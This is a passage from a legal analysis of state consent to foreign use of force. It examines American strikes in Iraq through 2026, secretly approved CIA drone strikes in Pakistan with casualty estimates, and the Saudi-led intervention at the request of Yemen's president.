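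Consent makes it unnecessary to settle the dispute, because an invited state does not have to prove that an armed attack occurred, that the group's conduct legally counts as one, or that the host has failed to stop the group. When Russia began bombing in Syria in September 2015 at the Syrian government's invitation, it had a simple answer to the charge of violating Syria's sovereignty, even if some of its bombing violated the law of armed conflict. The United States, which was bombing in Syria without the government's consent, had to rely on a doctrine that many states reject.

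### Soleimani and the vote of January 2020

Iraq had invited the United States to fight ISIL, but not to attack the Iraqi militias that were also fighting ISIL. Many of these militias, some of them close to Iran, belonged to the Popular Mobilization Forces (PMF), which Iraq made an "independent military formation" within its armed forces in 2016.

In December 2019 a rocket attack on an Iraqi base killed an American contractor. The United States blamed Kataib Hezbollah, a militia with brigades in the PMF, and bombed its positions in Iraq and Syria two days later. Iraq's prime minister, Adil Abdul-Mahdi, said that the US defence secretary had phoned him about half an hour before the bombing and that he had asked the secretary to call it off. If his account is right, the United States gave Iraq notice but went ahead after its head of government had refused consent.

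On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the commander of Iran's Quds Force, as he left Baghdad airport. The strike also killed Abu Mahdi al-Muhandis, the PMF's deputy head. Iraq complained to the Security Council that the United States had violated its sovereignty and the terms on which American troops were in the country. The United States told the Council that it had acted in self-defence against a series of attacks by Iran and the militias it supported. Agnès Callamard, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial killings, concluded that the United States had not shown that an attack was imminent and that the strike was unlawful.

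Iraq's consent could not justify the strike on Soleimani. As in the Congo case, permission to fight one enemy did not extend to others, and Soleimani was not a member of ISIL. Al-Ja'fari had also tied American help to the 2008 Strategic Framework Agreement, in which the United States promised not to launch attacks on other states from Iraq. Even a specific Iraqi invitation would not have been enough, because Soleimani was an officer of the Iranian state, not a private actor, and Iraq could not waive Iran's right to object to an attack on him.

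Two days after the strike, Iraq's parliament passed a resolution calling on the government to cancel its request for the coalition's help and to work towards the departure of all foreign forces. Most Kurdish and Sunni members stayed away. The resolution did not itself withdraw Iraq's consent, because it was not a statute and it left the next step to the government. A parliament is also not among the authorities that normally speak for a state in international law. The vote was still good evidence of what Iraq might do next, and it gave the prime minister political backing for telling the troops to leave.

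Abdul-Mahdi came close to withdrawing consent. He supported the resolution and within days asked the US secretary of state to send a delegation to arrange the withdrawal. The State Department replied that any delegation would discuss the two countries' partnership, not the removal of troops. Since a host can withdraw consent without formality, his request might have been enough to do so. It was at least clearer than Kabila's statement of July 1998.

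There are two reasons to doubt that consent had ended. Abdul-Mahdi had already resigned and was only a caretaker when he asked for talks about a departure, and he set no date for it. His successors also acted as if consent continued. In April 2021 the two governments jointly declared that American forces were in Iraq at its government's invitation to support the fight against ISIL. The better view is that Iraq's consent to that mission survived January 2020 but had never covered the strikes on the militias.

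The United States continued to justify such strikes as self-defence. In *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), which concerns the war with Iran, US ambassador Michael Waltz referred to more than 100 attacks on American personnel and facilities in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024. He did not say whether Iraq had agreed to any American response on its territory.

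### The end of the mission and the war with Iran

After an American strike killed a militia commander in Baghdad in January 2024, Iraq's government announced it would negotiate an end to the coalition's presence. Iraq and the United States issued a joint statement that September. Coalition troops then left their bases in stages until they remained only in the autonomous Kurdistan region (Al-Monitor, *US-led coalition ends mission in Iraq*, 2026).

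Ugandan troops had also stayed in Congo under a withdrawal timetable, and the ICJ still found their presence unlawful. But Uganda no longer had Congo's consent when it signed the timetable, whereas the coalition had Iraq's consent in 2024. The coalition's schedule set an end date for a presence that was already lawful.

The United States was at war with Iran during the last months of that schedule. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iraqi militias began attacking American bases and diplomatic buildings. In late March an air strike on a military clinic at Habbaniyah, in Anbar province, killed seven fighters, according to The New Arab's *'A heinous crime'* (2026). According to Shafaq News' *Iraq summons US, Iran envoys, moves to UN after strikes* (2026), Iraq decided to summon the American chargé d'affaires over attacks on PMF sites in Anbar and the Iranian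 ambassador over attacks on Kurdish forces in Erbil, and prepared a complaint to the Security Council. Iraq was still hosting American troops when its government granted the PMF a "right to respond", which Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iraq Summons US, Iran Representatives After Deadly Strikes* (2026) reported.

A larger attack followed on 28 July, when American and Saudi aircraft bombed PMF bases after drone attacks on US forces and Saudi oil facilities. The PMF put its losses at 20 dead and 32 wounded. President Trump told a Fox News correspondent that the strikes had been coordinated with Iraq's government. Deccan Chronicle's *Iraq Denies Approving Deadly US-Saudi Strikes on Its Territory* (2026) reported that a government spokesperson, Haider al-Aboudi, denied this, saying the government had known nothing about the strikes and had approved no attacks "on specific sites or groups in Iraq". Iraq's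 presidency called the strikes a "flagrant violation of Iraq's sovereignty", according to Xinhua's *Iraqi presidency condemns U.S.-Saudi strikes on paramilitary forces as "unacceptable aggression"* (2026).

Trump's claim would not establish consent even if it were accurate, because a government can receive a warning, or pass on the location of its own soldiers, without agreeing to an attack. In August 2014, independent evidence of an Iraqi request supported the word "coordination". In July 2026, the Iraqi statements all indicated a lack of consent. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iraq condemns US-Saudi strikes on Iran-backed militias* (2026), the prime minister's office added that it was for Iraq's government to deal with threats arising on Iraqi soil. The National Security Council said that Iraq had been looking into the Saudi and American complaints at the time of the strikes. Both statements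 read as a response to any suggestion that Iraq was unwilling to act, though neither shows that it was able to.

It is also uncertain whether the targets were private actors. The United States described them as Iran-aligned militants, while the PMF said the aircraft had hit an official security headquarters. Al-Auqaili (2026), in *What Was America Attacking in Iraq?*, suggests both descriptions may be true. Lahib Higel of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, similarly says in ABC News' *Iraq's balancing act is only getting harder* (2026) that most PMF brigades report to the Iraqi command on paper but have kept their old command structures.

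Each description of the brigades creates a problem for the government that prefers it. If they are organs of the Iraqi state, the United States and Saudi Arabia bombed Iraq's armed forces, but Iraq may be responsible for drone attacks the brigades carried out, even against orders. If they are private groups, Iraq is not automatically responsible for what they do, but the two states that bombed them must rely on the unwilling or unable doctrine. The facts are also disputed, because the militias denied launching the drones.

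On 12 August, Prime Minister Ali al-Zaidi announced a final agreement on the coalition's departure, after which Iraq would be "free from any foreign military presence" (The National, *Iraq and US reach final agreement on anti-ISIS coalition withdrawal*, 2026). The last troops left Erbil on 30 September. The Pentagon declared the operation formally over, citing the 2024 joint statement (Gulf Times, *US formally concludes mission in Iraq*, 2026). Al-Zaidi named 1 October Sovereignty Day.

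He had also promised to disarm the militias by the day the troops left. Three weeks before that deadline, Georgy and Rasheed (2026), in *Explainer-Why is US ally Iraq unable to disarm Iran's militia allies?*, warned that he could face a credibility crisis if the militias refused, and some of the most powerful had already said they would. The war with Iran was still going on when the troops left, so the United States may well want to strike the militias again. The two governments still plan to cooperate on security, but a general plan of that kind is not consent to an air strike. An American attack on a militia in Iraq would now need either new and specific permission from Baghdad or a claim of self-defence of the kind Iraq has protested against since 2019.

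## Pakistan, 2004–2018: secret consent

Pakistan never publicly agreed to the CIA drone strikes on its territory between 2004 and 2018, whereas Iraq asked for American air strikes in a letter that the UN published. Pakistani governments regularly condemned the drone strikes, but there is good evidence that Pakistani leaders privately approved many of them. Whether those strikes were lawful between Pakistan and the United States depends on who gave the approval and when it ended.

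Nearly all the strikes hit the Federally Administered Tribal Areas (FATA), a semi-autonomous region on the Afghan border. Members of al-Qaida and the Taliban had taken refuge there after the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001. Most of the missiles landed in two of its districts, North and South Waziristan.

### Musharraf's approvals, 2004–2008

In June 2004 a missile killed Nek Muhammad, a militant commander who had been fighting the Pakistani army in South Waziristan. The army claimed responsibility, but the missile came from a CIA drone, in the agency's first drone strike in Pakistan. The journalist Mark Mazzetti reported in 2013 that the killing was part of a bargain between the CIA and Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), Pakistan's main intelligence agency. Under the bargain, the ISI allowed CIA drones into the tribal areas but insisted on approving each strike. The United States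 would never acknowledge the strikes, and Pakistan would either take credit for them or say nothing.

General Pervez Musharraf, who was president at the time, partly confirmed this in a television interview in April 2013. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2013), he said his government had given approval "only on very few occasions", which he put at two or three. The CIA carried out roughly ten strikes before the end of 2007, so his admission does not account for most of them. But he had just returned from exile to stand for election, so he had good reason to give a low number.

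Ben Emmerson, then the UN's expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, went further in a report that October. He found "strong evidence" that senior members of Pakistan's military and intelligence services had actively approved strikes between June 2004 and June 2008. In his view, senior government figures had at least acquiesced to the strikes and had sometimes approved them. Dawn pointed out that he did not explain what the evidence was.

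### Private approval and public protest, 2008–2011

An elected government took office in March 2008, and its prime minister, Yousaf Raza Gilani, opposed the strikes in public. That August he privately told American diplomats that he did not mind the strikes as long as they hit the right people. "We'll protest in the National Assembly and then ignore it," he said, according to a US embassy cable that WikiLeaks later published. According to *Consent and the use of force* (Byrne 2016), a study of American drone strikes in three countries, the army chief, General Ashfaq Kayani, also covertly asked for more American drones over Pakistan that year. His request does not clearly show consent to strikes, because he may have wanted the drones for surveillance.

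Some evidence suggests that Pakistan also influenced the choice of targets. *Consent to the Use of Force and International Law Supremacy* (Deeks 2013) cites Amnesty International's claim that in March 2009 the Obama administration offered President Asif Ali Zardari more control over whom the drones attacked. Amnesty reported that the drones increasingly struck Taliban fighters who were attacking Pakistani forces.

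Some of the drones flew from Shamsi, an air base in western Pakistan. A government that lets a foreign intelligence service launch armed aircraft from its territory can hardly claim not to know about them. Deeks notes that Pakistan's military tried to distance itself from the base by saying it was United Arab Emirates territory.

The most detailed evidence is an October 2013 *Washington Post* account of secret CIA documents and Pakistani diplomatic memos from late 2007 to late 2011. These records covered at least 65 strikes, and the CIA had prepared many of the documents to brief Pakistani officials. A briefing after a strike shows only that Pakistan knew about it, but a 2010 document described a strike on a location chosen "at the request of your government", which is evidence of agreement. Byrne concludes that the documents strongly suggest valid consent during those years.

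### The end of consent, 2011–2018

Relations collapsed in 2011. In May, American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan without telling its government beforehand, and in November, NATO aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at a border post. Pakistan ordered the United States to leave Shamsi air base, and the Americans left by mid-December. The strikes resumed in January 2012 with drones based in Afghanistan.

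On 12 April 2012 Pakistan's parliament unanimously approved foreign-policy guidelines that called for an end to drone strikes. Under the guidelines, the government was to make no verbal agreements with foreign states on national security and to treat any existing ones as lapsed. The Independent reported that when Emmerson visited Islamabad in March 2013, officials cited parliament's resolutions to him to show that Pakistan was not tacitly involved in the strikes.

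Emmerson accepted their account. In a statement in Scoop's *Human rights and counter-terrorism in Pakistan* (2013), he said Pakistan "does not consent to the use of drones by the United States" and that the campaign violated its sovereignty. He had met ministers and civilian officials, but according to Dawn, army and ISI representatives did not meet him on that visit. He therefore had not heard from the institutions most likely to have made a secret arrangement.

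Pakistan's ambassador to the UN went further in October 2013, telling the organization that his government had given "no explicit or implicit consent, approval or acquiescence", according to Dawn. That is hard to believe of the years before 2012. Pakistan's UN mission had also called the conclusions of Emmerson's new report "compelling", even though one of them was that senior Pakistani figures had approved strikes until 2008.

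Nawaz Sharif became prime minister in June 2013 and publicly demanded an end to the strikes. Byrne treats this as an unambiguous withdrawal of consent and finds no suggestion that Sharif privately said otherwise. Byrne counts at least 38 further strikes by September 2015. In May 2016 a drone killed the leader of the Afghan Taliban, Mullah Akhtar Mansour, in Balochistan, well outside the tribal areas, and Pakistan protested again. The last reported strikes were in 2018.

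Consent may have ended before Sharif took office. Closing one base left Pakistan's airspace open, and a parliament does not normally speak for a state abroad. But by March 2013 the government itself was repeating parliament's position to the UN. In the Congo case the ICJ inferred withdrawal from an accusation made at a summit, and by that approach Pakistan had probably withdrawn consent by Emmerson's visit. From then on the United States needed to claim self-defence and rely on the disputed argument that Pakistan was unwilling or unable to act. Pakistani officials told Emmerson that this suggestion was an affront to the many Pakistanis whom terrorists had killed.

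### Estimates of the dead

Because neither government published a record of the strikes, estimates of the number of people killed differ widely. Pakistan's foreign ministry gave Emmerson its own figures in March 2013. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom, compiled an independent estimate from news reports, court papers and fieldwork. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths in air campaigns, has archived that estimate. Local officials in Waziristan gave a third set of figures to the Peshawar High Court.

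| Source | Period | People killed | Civilians among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | 2004 to March 2013 (330 strikes) | at least 2,200 | at least 400, and 200 more who were probably non-combatants |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 2004 to March 2013 | 2,536–3,577 | 411–884 |
| North Waziristan officials | five years to December 2012 | 943 | 896 |
| South Waziristan officials | five years to June 2012 (70 strikes) | no total given | 553 |

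The foreign ministry warned that its count of civilians was probably too low. The figures from Waziristan are probably too high, because the officials divided the dead into local civilians and foreigners and had no category for Pakistani militants. American officials claimed that civilian deaths were typically in single digits each year, but none of these sources supports that. The Bureau's final revised tally for the whole campaign was 430 strikes, which killed between 2,515 and 4,026 people, including 424 to 969 civilians.

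### Whether secret consent is valid

Byrne concludes that consent can be valid even if both governments hide it, because no rule requires consent to be public. The legal scholar Sikander Shah called secret consent "legally questionable", relying on the League of Nations' ban on secret treaties. Byrne replies that the ban concerned treaties and applies to consent only by analogy.

Article 102 of the UN Charter replaced that ban with a milder rule. States must register their international agreements with the UN and cannot rely on unregistered ones before a UN organ. Sean Murphy, who also defends secret consent, argues that a state can keep its consent confidential because it could reveal it later in "whatever venue is necessary". But Deeks argues that consent to force usually amounts to a binding international agreement, even when oral. If she is right, Article 102 might prevent a state that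 had kept the agreement secret from relying on it before the ICJ, where it would most need to.

The main objection to secret consent is that nobody else can check it. In February 2013 missiles hit two places in the tribal areas, and the *New York Times* reported that Pakistan might have fired them. Pakistan's military denied it. Deeks (2013), in *Drone Strikes in Pakistan*, pointed out that Pakistan had made it easier to hide its own strikes by consenting to American ones. Outsiders could not tell which state had carried out an attack, so they could not tell whether it was within the limits Pakistan had set.

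Another objection is that the public denial may be the state's real position. A private assurance comes from one or two people, who may be exceeding their authority or telling a powerful ally what it wants to hear. The government makes its denial in the state's name and has to defend it at home. But before 2012 Pakistan let the CIA use Shamsi and accepted the agency's briefings, which fits the private assurances much better than the denials.

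Secrecy also makes consent hard to withdraw. Once Gilani had told the Americans to disregard his protests, his government had no obvious way to show that a later protest was sincere. If the United States could keep treating every public refusal as insincere, Pakistan would have lost the right to withdraw its consent. A sensible rule would accept secret consent as valid but require a state that relies on it to take later public refusals at face value unless someone with authority tells it otherwise. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, set a similar standard in 2013. Dawn quotes him as saying that states need not publish consent but must be clear with each other that it covers force and what its limits are.

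A rule that recognized only public consent would avoid these problems, but Deeks expects states to reject it because they would not agree to publish confidential military arrangements.

### Whose approval counted

Most early approvals came from generals and intelligence officers, who by default cannot consent to foreign force on the state's behalf. Heyns wrote that consent from "particular agencies or departments of the Government" is not enough, and that if senior and junior officials disagree, the senior officials' view prevails.

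Murphy has suggested that Pakistan's army chief may have had the power to consent, but Byrne says Murphy offers no evidence for this. Under the constitution, the president appoints the army chief on the prime minister's advice, and the prime minister is the main official who can consent to foreign force. Murphy's suggestion is not absurd, since generals have ruled Pakistan for about half its history and have usually controlled security policy under civilian governments. A foreign state that wants a reliable answer about Pakistani airspace might well ask the army chief. But if the army chief's consent were enough, the foreign state could go to whichever official was most likely to agree, and an army could authorize the bombing of its own country against its government's wishes.

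The problem is less serious for the Musharraf years. Musharraf was head of state until August 2008 and also army chief until November 2007, so his approval bound Pakistan whichever office he was acting in. An ISI officer who approved a strike with Musharraf's knowledge was passing on the president's decision. If the ISI approved other strikes without telling him, those approvals did not bind the state.

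For 2008 to 2011, Byrne infers consent from the CIA documents but does not say which official gave it. Gilani is the best candidate, because he was head of government and the cable records him speaking to the state that would carry out the strikes. For the period after Sharif's withdrawal, Byrne concludes that there is too little evidence for any state to rely on Pakistani consent. General Raheel Sharif, then army chief, was reportedly seeking American help against militants, but that could not override the prime minister's refusal.

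Another doubt is whether the government could consent to force in the tribal areas. Acts of Pakistan's parliament did not apply there unless the president approved them, and Murphy writes that militants had taken over so much of the region that the government might have been unable to consent. Byrne disagrees because the constitution made the region part of Pakistan and the government controlled most of the rest of the country. He also cites Mali, whose government invited French forces in 2013 to fight in a northern region it had lost entirely.

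### Toleration and consent

American officials relied on Pakistan's inaction as well as its words as evidence of consent. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2012 that the CIA faxed the ISI about once a month, listing the areas where it intended to strike. The ISI used to acknowledge the faxes but stopped after the bin Laden raid. It still kept other aircraft out of the areas, and the US government inferred Pakistan's tacit consent from this and from the lack of a reply.

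Byrne accepts that consent can be tacit but requires it to express the state's "true, voluntary and clear intention". He compares this to the waiver of a legal claim, which a state can make by its conduct only if the conduct is unequivocal. The ISI's silence does not meet that standard. The ISI had no power to bind Pakistan, and by September 2012 both parliament and the foreign ministry had told the United States to stop. Clearing the airspace is ambiguous too, because a government that expects a strike it cannot prevent will want to keep airliners away from it.

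Pakistan had a modern air force and could probably have shot down the slow, unarmoured drones. It could also have raised the strikes at the Security Council. But it depended on American aid and had reason to fear retaliation. Failure to resist should not count as consent, because the weakest states are the least able to resist.

In 2008 Gilani told the United States that he did not mind the strikes, set a condition about their targets and said his protests would be for show. This was more than toleration and close to permission, but an offhand comment to a diplomat is a weak basis for a campaign that lasted years.

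The legal scholar Arnulf Lorca would go much further and treat consent as implied whenever a host state is too weak to deal with an armed group. He would also impose conditions on the intervening state, including a fund for the families of civilians killed and a role for local communities in decisions about targets. Under this approach, Pakistan's consent would not necessarily have ended when Pakistan withdrew it in 2013. Byrne rejects the approach because it ignores what weak states decide. It is a version of the unwilling or unable doctrine with better terms for the victims, and calling it consent obscures that the host may have refused.

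### The Peshawar judgment of 2013

On 17 March 2011 a drone strike on a gathering of tribal elders in North Waziristan killed dozens of civilians. Even General Kayani condemned it. One of the dead was the father of Malik Noor Khan. With help from a Pakistani charity, the Foundation for Fundamental Rights, Khan asked a court to order Pakistan's government to stop the strikes. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pakistan Peshawar High Court, Malik Noor Khan vs Federation of Pakistan*, his case relied on the constitutional rights to security of the person and due process.

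The Peshawar High Court decided his petition together with three similar ones on 9 May 2013, and ruled in his favour. It was the first Pakistani court to decide whether the strikes were legal, as the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Case Watch* notes. Chief Justice Dost Muhammad Khan held that the strikes were war crimes and violated human rights, the UN Charter and Pakistan's sovereignty, and that the United States owed the victims' families compensation.

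He ordered Pakistan's government to warn the United States and, if the warning failed, to shoot down the drones. It also had to complain to the Security Council, turn to the General Assembly if the United States used its veto, and ask the UN Secretary-General for a war crimes tribunal. If the United States then ignored a UN resolution, Pakistan was to cut all ties with it and refuse it any logistical help.

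The judge noted an American claim that Musharraf had consented verbally, but found no written consent in either country. He held that a state may strike its enemies in another state only if the host consents "in writing", the two states collaborate and the Security Council approves. Under international law, valid consent need not be written, and a strike made with it does not need the Council's approval.

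The finding that Pakistan had not consented also rested on incomplete evidence. According to Dawn, a government lawyer had told the court that Pakistan had no agreement with the United States to allow the strikes. That may have been true when the court heard the case in April 2013, but it was probably not true when Noor Khan's father died in March 2011, because the CIA documents that emerged five months after the judgment cover that period. Because the government kept its consent secret, the judges ruled on sovereignty without the fact that mattered most to their ruling.

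The judgment came two days before a general election. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Pakistani court rules CIA drone strikes are illegal* (2013), the next government would have to obey it or appeal to the Supreme Court. Sharif's government protested the strikes but did not carry out the court's order to shoot down the drones.

Kareem Khan, whose brother and son were killed in a 2009 strike in Waziristan, wanted the police to charge Jonathan Banks, a former CIA official in Pakistan, with murder. JURIST's *Pakistan court orders arrest of former CIA official over drone strike* (2014) reported that the Islamabad High Court had ordered Banks's arrest, although he had left the country in 2010 and was unlikely to return. JURIST's *Pakistan court orders case against CIA member for drone deaths* (2015) reported that the court later rejected an argument that it lacked jurisdiction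 because the strike took place in the tribal areas. Even if Pakistan's consent made a strike lawful between the two states, it did not automatically protect the people who carried it out from prosecution under Pakistani law.

### Deeks's duty to inquire

If Pakistan's constitution did not allow its own forces to kill people in this way, its government may also have lacked the power to let the CIA do it. Host states cannot waive rules of international law that bind them. Deeks argues that they should not be able to waive their domestic law either, because a government should not be able to give another state a power it does not have itself.

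At present, international law often lets a state take another state's consent at face value, without asking whether it breaks that state's own laws. Deeks calls this supremacy, and she thinks it usually does good, since human rights treaties tend to protect people better than the domestic laws they override. When a state consents to force, supremacy often has the opposite effect, because it lets the government escape domestic laws that protect people better than the secret arrangement does.

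She gives several reasons a government might want to do this. A president or intelligence chief can make the arrangement without going through parliament, and the public may never learn of it. The targets are often foreigners with few local defenders, and the host may be under international pressure to suppress them. She imagines Pakistan asking the United States to bomb a local group that Pakistan treats as a police problem. Pakistan could not lawfully bomb the group itself, and the United States is not at war with the group.

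Deeks would require the intervening state, before relying on the host's consent, to ask whether the host regards the situation as an armed conflict or a police matter, and whether the host could lawfully carry out the operation itself. On the second question, it would ask the host to identify the relevant laws and confirm that they allow the operation. The intervening state could accept any reasonable answer. It could use more planes and bombs than the host has, but not a kind of force that the host's law forbids, such as cluster munitions if the host has banned them.

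If the intervening state did not ask about the host's law and its operation then broke that law, it could not use the consent as a defence. A state that asked but made an honest mistake would not be liable. The duty to ask would matter little to a state with another legal basis for force, such as self-defence. American officials mainly justified the drone campaign in public as self-defence, so the duty might not have stopped any strikes in Pakistan. But the United States would have had to defend that weaker argument without relying on Pakistan's consent.

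Pakistan's answers would also have been awkward, because it described its own operations in the tribal areas as law enforcement, which would normally rule out killing suspects with missiles. Many outside observers thought it was in an armed conflict, and Deeks would let the host's classification set the limit only if it was objectively reasonable. The United States could therefore have disputed Pakistan's answer, and the duty would have led to an argument about the facts.

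A more serious difficulty is that the officials who answer the questions may be the ones who gave the consent. Deeks concedes this, citing the Swiss judge Luzius Wildhaber. If the CIA had asked the ISI whether the strikes were constitutional, it would have learned only what the ISI wanted it to believe. Under her proposal, states with strong rights protections would also have more trouble getting military help than states with weak ones. She accepts that result because the stronger protections are promises those states made to their citizens.

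### The narrower rule in Article 46

The existing rule is much less demanding. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot escape a treaty by arguing that its consent broke its own law, unless the breach was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance about who is competent to conclude treaties. A breach is manifest if it would be objectively evident to any state acting normally and in good faith. The Convention covers written treaties, so it applies to a secret oral understanding only by analogy.

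Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can invoke its internal law to invalidate its consent only if the consent manifestly violated a fundamental rule about who may conclude treaties. Even if every strike plainly violated the right to life in Pakistan's constitution, as the Peshawar High Court thought, Article 46 would not have helped Pakistan, because that right is not such a rule. An army chief's lack of power to consent does concern who may conclude treaties, and the violation would be manifest because anyone could read the constitution. But his consent would fail anyway, because he was the wrong person to give it. The parliamentary guidelines of April 2012 come closest to meeting the test, since they publicly told the government to make no verbal security agreements. They were not part of the constitution, though, and it is doubtful that they would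 count as fundamental.

The ICJ has also held that states have no general obligation to keep themselves informed of constitutional developments in other states. In a 2002 case with Cameroon, Nigeria argued that its former head of state had signed a boundary declaration without the approval its constitution required. The Court replied that limits on a head of state's authority are not manifest unless the state has properly publicized them.

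Deeks's duty to inquire is therefore a proposal for new law, and she acknowledges that states would have to change their practice. She borrows part of Article 46's test. Under her proposal, an intervening state relying on consent alone would have to obey only the host's "open and notorious" laws, such as its constitution and public treaties. But she applies the test to laws that protect individuals, which the drafters of Article 46 left out.

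A smaller change might be easier for states to accept. The legal scholars Malgosia Fitzmaurice and Olufemi Elias have suggested that a state signing a boundary treaty should get the other side's assurance that the treaty is constitutional, if there are grounds for doubt. For air strikes, the head of government could give a similar assurance. Gilani would then have had to confirm to the United States, as prime minister, that Pakistan's constitution allowed the strikes he was condemning in parliament. If he had refused, the United States would have known it could not rely on his private remarks.

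## Yemen since 2002: consent from a government losing control

Yemen's government lost its capital in September 2014 and went into exile six months later, whereas Pakistan's governments held their capital throughout the CIA's drone campaign. Most other states still treated Yemen's government as entitled to invite foreign forces. The American strikes on al-Qaida in Yemen and a Saudi-led war against the Houthis, a movement from the country's north, both depended on the government's consent.

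### Saleh's secret and Hadi's openness

In November 2002 a CIA drone killed Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, an al-Qaida suspect, in his car east of the capital, Sanaa. Yemeni officials said explosives in the car had gone off. When the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, confirmed on television that the strike was American, a Yemeni general said, "This is why it is difficult to make deals with the United States." He was objecting to the publicity and took for granted that there had been a deal.

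President Ali Abdullah Saleh continued to hide the American role. After US cruise missiles killed dozens of civilians at al-Majalah in December 2009, his government said Yemeni aircraft had carried out the attack. A month later he told the American general David Petraeus, "We'll continue saying the bombs are ours, not yours," according to an embassy cable that WikiLeaks published. But he refused to let American personnel enter the area of operations. Because Saleh was head of state, his authority to consent is less doubtful than that of Pakistan's intelligence officers.

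Mass protests forced Saleh to sign away his powers in November 2011. His vice-president, Abd Rabbu Mansour Hadi, was the only candidate in the February 2012 election. Hadi stopped hiding Yemen's consent and told the *Washington Post* in September 2012 that he personally approved every American strike. According to Just Security's *Yemen's consent for U.S. counterterrorism operations*, his government told the UN expert Ben Emmerson that the United States routinely asked for consent case by case and did not strike if Yemen refused. The United States did not officially confirm Yemen's consent until 2016, and even then did not say who gave it or on what terms.

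Other Yemeni institutions opposed the strikes. The National Dialogue Conference, whose several hundred delegates were settling the principles of a new constitution, voted against drone strikes in 2013. After an American strike hit a wedding procession that December, parliament passed a non-binding motion to ban drone strikes. As with the parliamentary votes in Iraq and Pakistan, neither vote withdrew the state's consent, and the president went on approving strikes.

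Deeks had worried that governments might use foreign force to escape their own laws, and *Targeting Non-Al Qaeda Members in Yemen* (Deeks 2014) applied that worry to Yemen. She also asked what would happen if Yemen and the United States disagreed about whom they could lawfully target. She suggested that the stricter view might prevail in practice, but there was too little public information to tell.

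### The request of March 2015

The Houthis took control of Sanaa in September 2014 with the help of forces loyal to Saleh, their former enemy. In January 2015 they put Hadi and members of his cabinet under house arrest, and the whole government resigned. The Houthis then announced that they were dissolving parliament and setting up their own ruling bodies. Hadi escaped to the southern port of Aden and withdrew his resignation.

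On 24 March 2015, with Houthi forces advancing on Aden, President Hadi wrote to the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Gulf monarchies, asking for immediate support "in every form", including military intervention. He then fled to Riyadh. Saudi Arabia and its partners began bombing on 26 March. The Saudi ambassador in Washington said their aim was to protect Yemen's people and "its legitimate government from a takeover by the Houthis".

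Hadi and the Saudi-led coalition both cited self-defence under Article 51. *The Saudi-led Military Intervention in Yemen's Civil War* (Ferro and Ruys, 2018) rejects that argument. Yemenis were attacking other Yemenis, so there was no armed attack from outside unless Iran was sufficiently involved in the Houthi campaign. The Saudi ambassador spoke only of reports that Iran was supplying weapons, training and advisers, and a US State Department spokesperson had seen no evidence that Iran commanded the Houthis. There was also no sign of an imminent Houthi attack on Saudi Arabia. The legality of the campaign therefore depended on Hadi's request.

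It was unclear which states could act on that request. Hadi had addressed it to the Gulf monarchies, but the coalition also included Egypt, Jordan, Morocco, Sudan and Senegal, and the United States supplied intelligence and refuelled coalition aircraft. Just Security's *The Extent and Validity of Yemen's Consent* pointed out in 2018 that a state that receives consent cannot pass it on to another without the host's permission. It concluded that the American help was probably within the request, because the United States was acting only through the coalition and refuelled coalition aircraft outside Yemeni airspace. Yemen's ambassador in Washington had also publicly asked for the help to continue.

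### Recognition and effective control

In March 2015 other states recognized Hadi as president, but the Houthis held the capital and most state institutions. Lawyers usually ask whether a government in that position has effective control of the state's territory and whether other states widely recognize it.

Under a strict control test, Hadi could not have validly invited foreign forces. He had lost Sanaa and large parts of the country, and he left for Riyadh straight after making the request. The rationale is that a government that cannot exercise the state's powers should not be able to delegate them to a foreign army. The test also protects a population from a war fought in the name of a leader it has driven out.

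Few lawyers apply the test so strictly. Under international law, the established government is traditionally presumed to represent the state until a civil war ends, even if it is losing. Forces loyal to Hadi were still resisting in the south and east, so the presumption applied to his government.

President Hadi easily met the test of international recognition. Two days before his request, the Security Council issued a statement supporting his legitimacy as president. On 14 April it adopted Resolution 2216, which reaffirmed that support and noted his letter asking for military help. Under the Virginia-Georgetown manual, the resolution would settle who could consent. But the bombing had started 19 days earlier, so its legality on the first day depended on the Council's non-binding statement and on recognition by individual states.

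Some writers add that a government's lawful origin can partly make up for its lack of control. Hadi's legal claim to office was mixed. Voters had elected him unopposed for a two-year transition, but a one-year extension had run out by February 2015. His resignation is a weaker objection to his claim than his expired term, because he was a prisoner when he resigned and parliament never gave the acceptance that Yemen's constitution required.

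Most states accepted Hadi's request. The Arab League welcomed the operation, and the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Canada supported it. Iran condemned it and Russia said it had no legal foundation, while Iraq objected to bringing in outside forces. When the Security Council debated Yemen in April, no member openly questioned the campaign's legality.

A year earlier, most states had rejected a similar request. Russia had told the Council that Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine's president, had asked for Russian troops after he fled Kyiv. Like Hadi, he had been elected and had lost his capital. But Ukraine's parliament had voted to remove him, and most states were already dealing with the new government. The legal scholar Zachary Vermeer asked in 2015 whether states were applying a double standard to presidents who flee. They were if a president's power to consent depends on controlling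 the country, since neither man did, but not if it depends on recognition by other states.

Ferro and Ruys tentatively conclude that widespread recognition can make up for a government's substantial loss of control. In similar cases, West African troops restored Sierra Leone's ousted president in 1998 and entered the Gambia in 2017 at the request of a president who had taken his oath in an embassy in Senegal. Deeks thought Hadi's consent would have been more robust if he had still held power, but called the Yemen operation "just another example to add to the pile".

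Relying on recognition is dangerous because other states decide whom to recognize, and they may include the states that want to intervene. Ruys and Ferro (2016) wrote in *Weathering the Storm* that the campaign exposed the doctrine's "indeterminacy and proneness to abuse". But a test based only on control would be worse. It would reward anyone who could seize a capital quickly, and it would have let the Houthis invite Iranian troops as soon as they had taken enough of the country.

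The best reading of the practice is that recognition determines which government can consent, provided that government is still contesting the war. Control still matters because a government that no longer holds or fights for any territory is a government in name only. The traditional presumption in favor of the recognized government was also designed for wars that end, and it becomes harder to defend if the other side governs the same cities for ten years.

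### Consent from Riyadh

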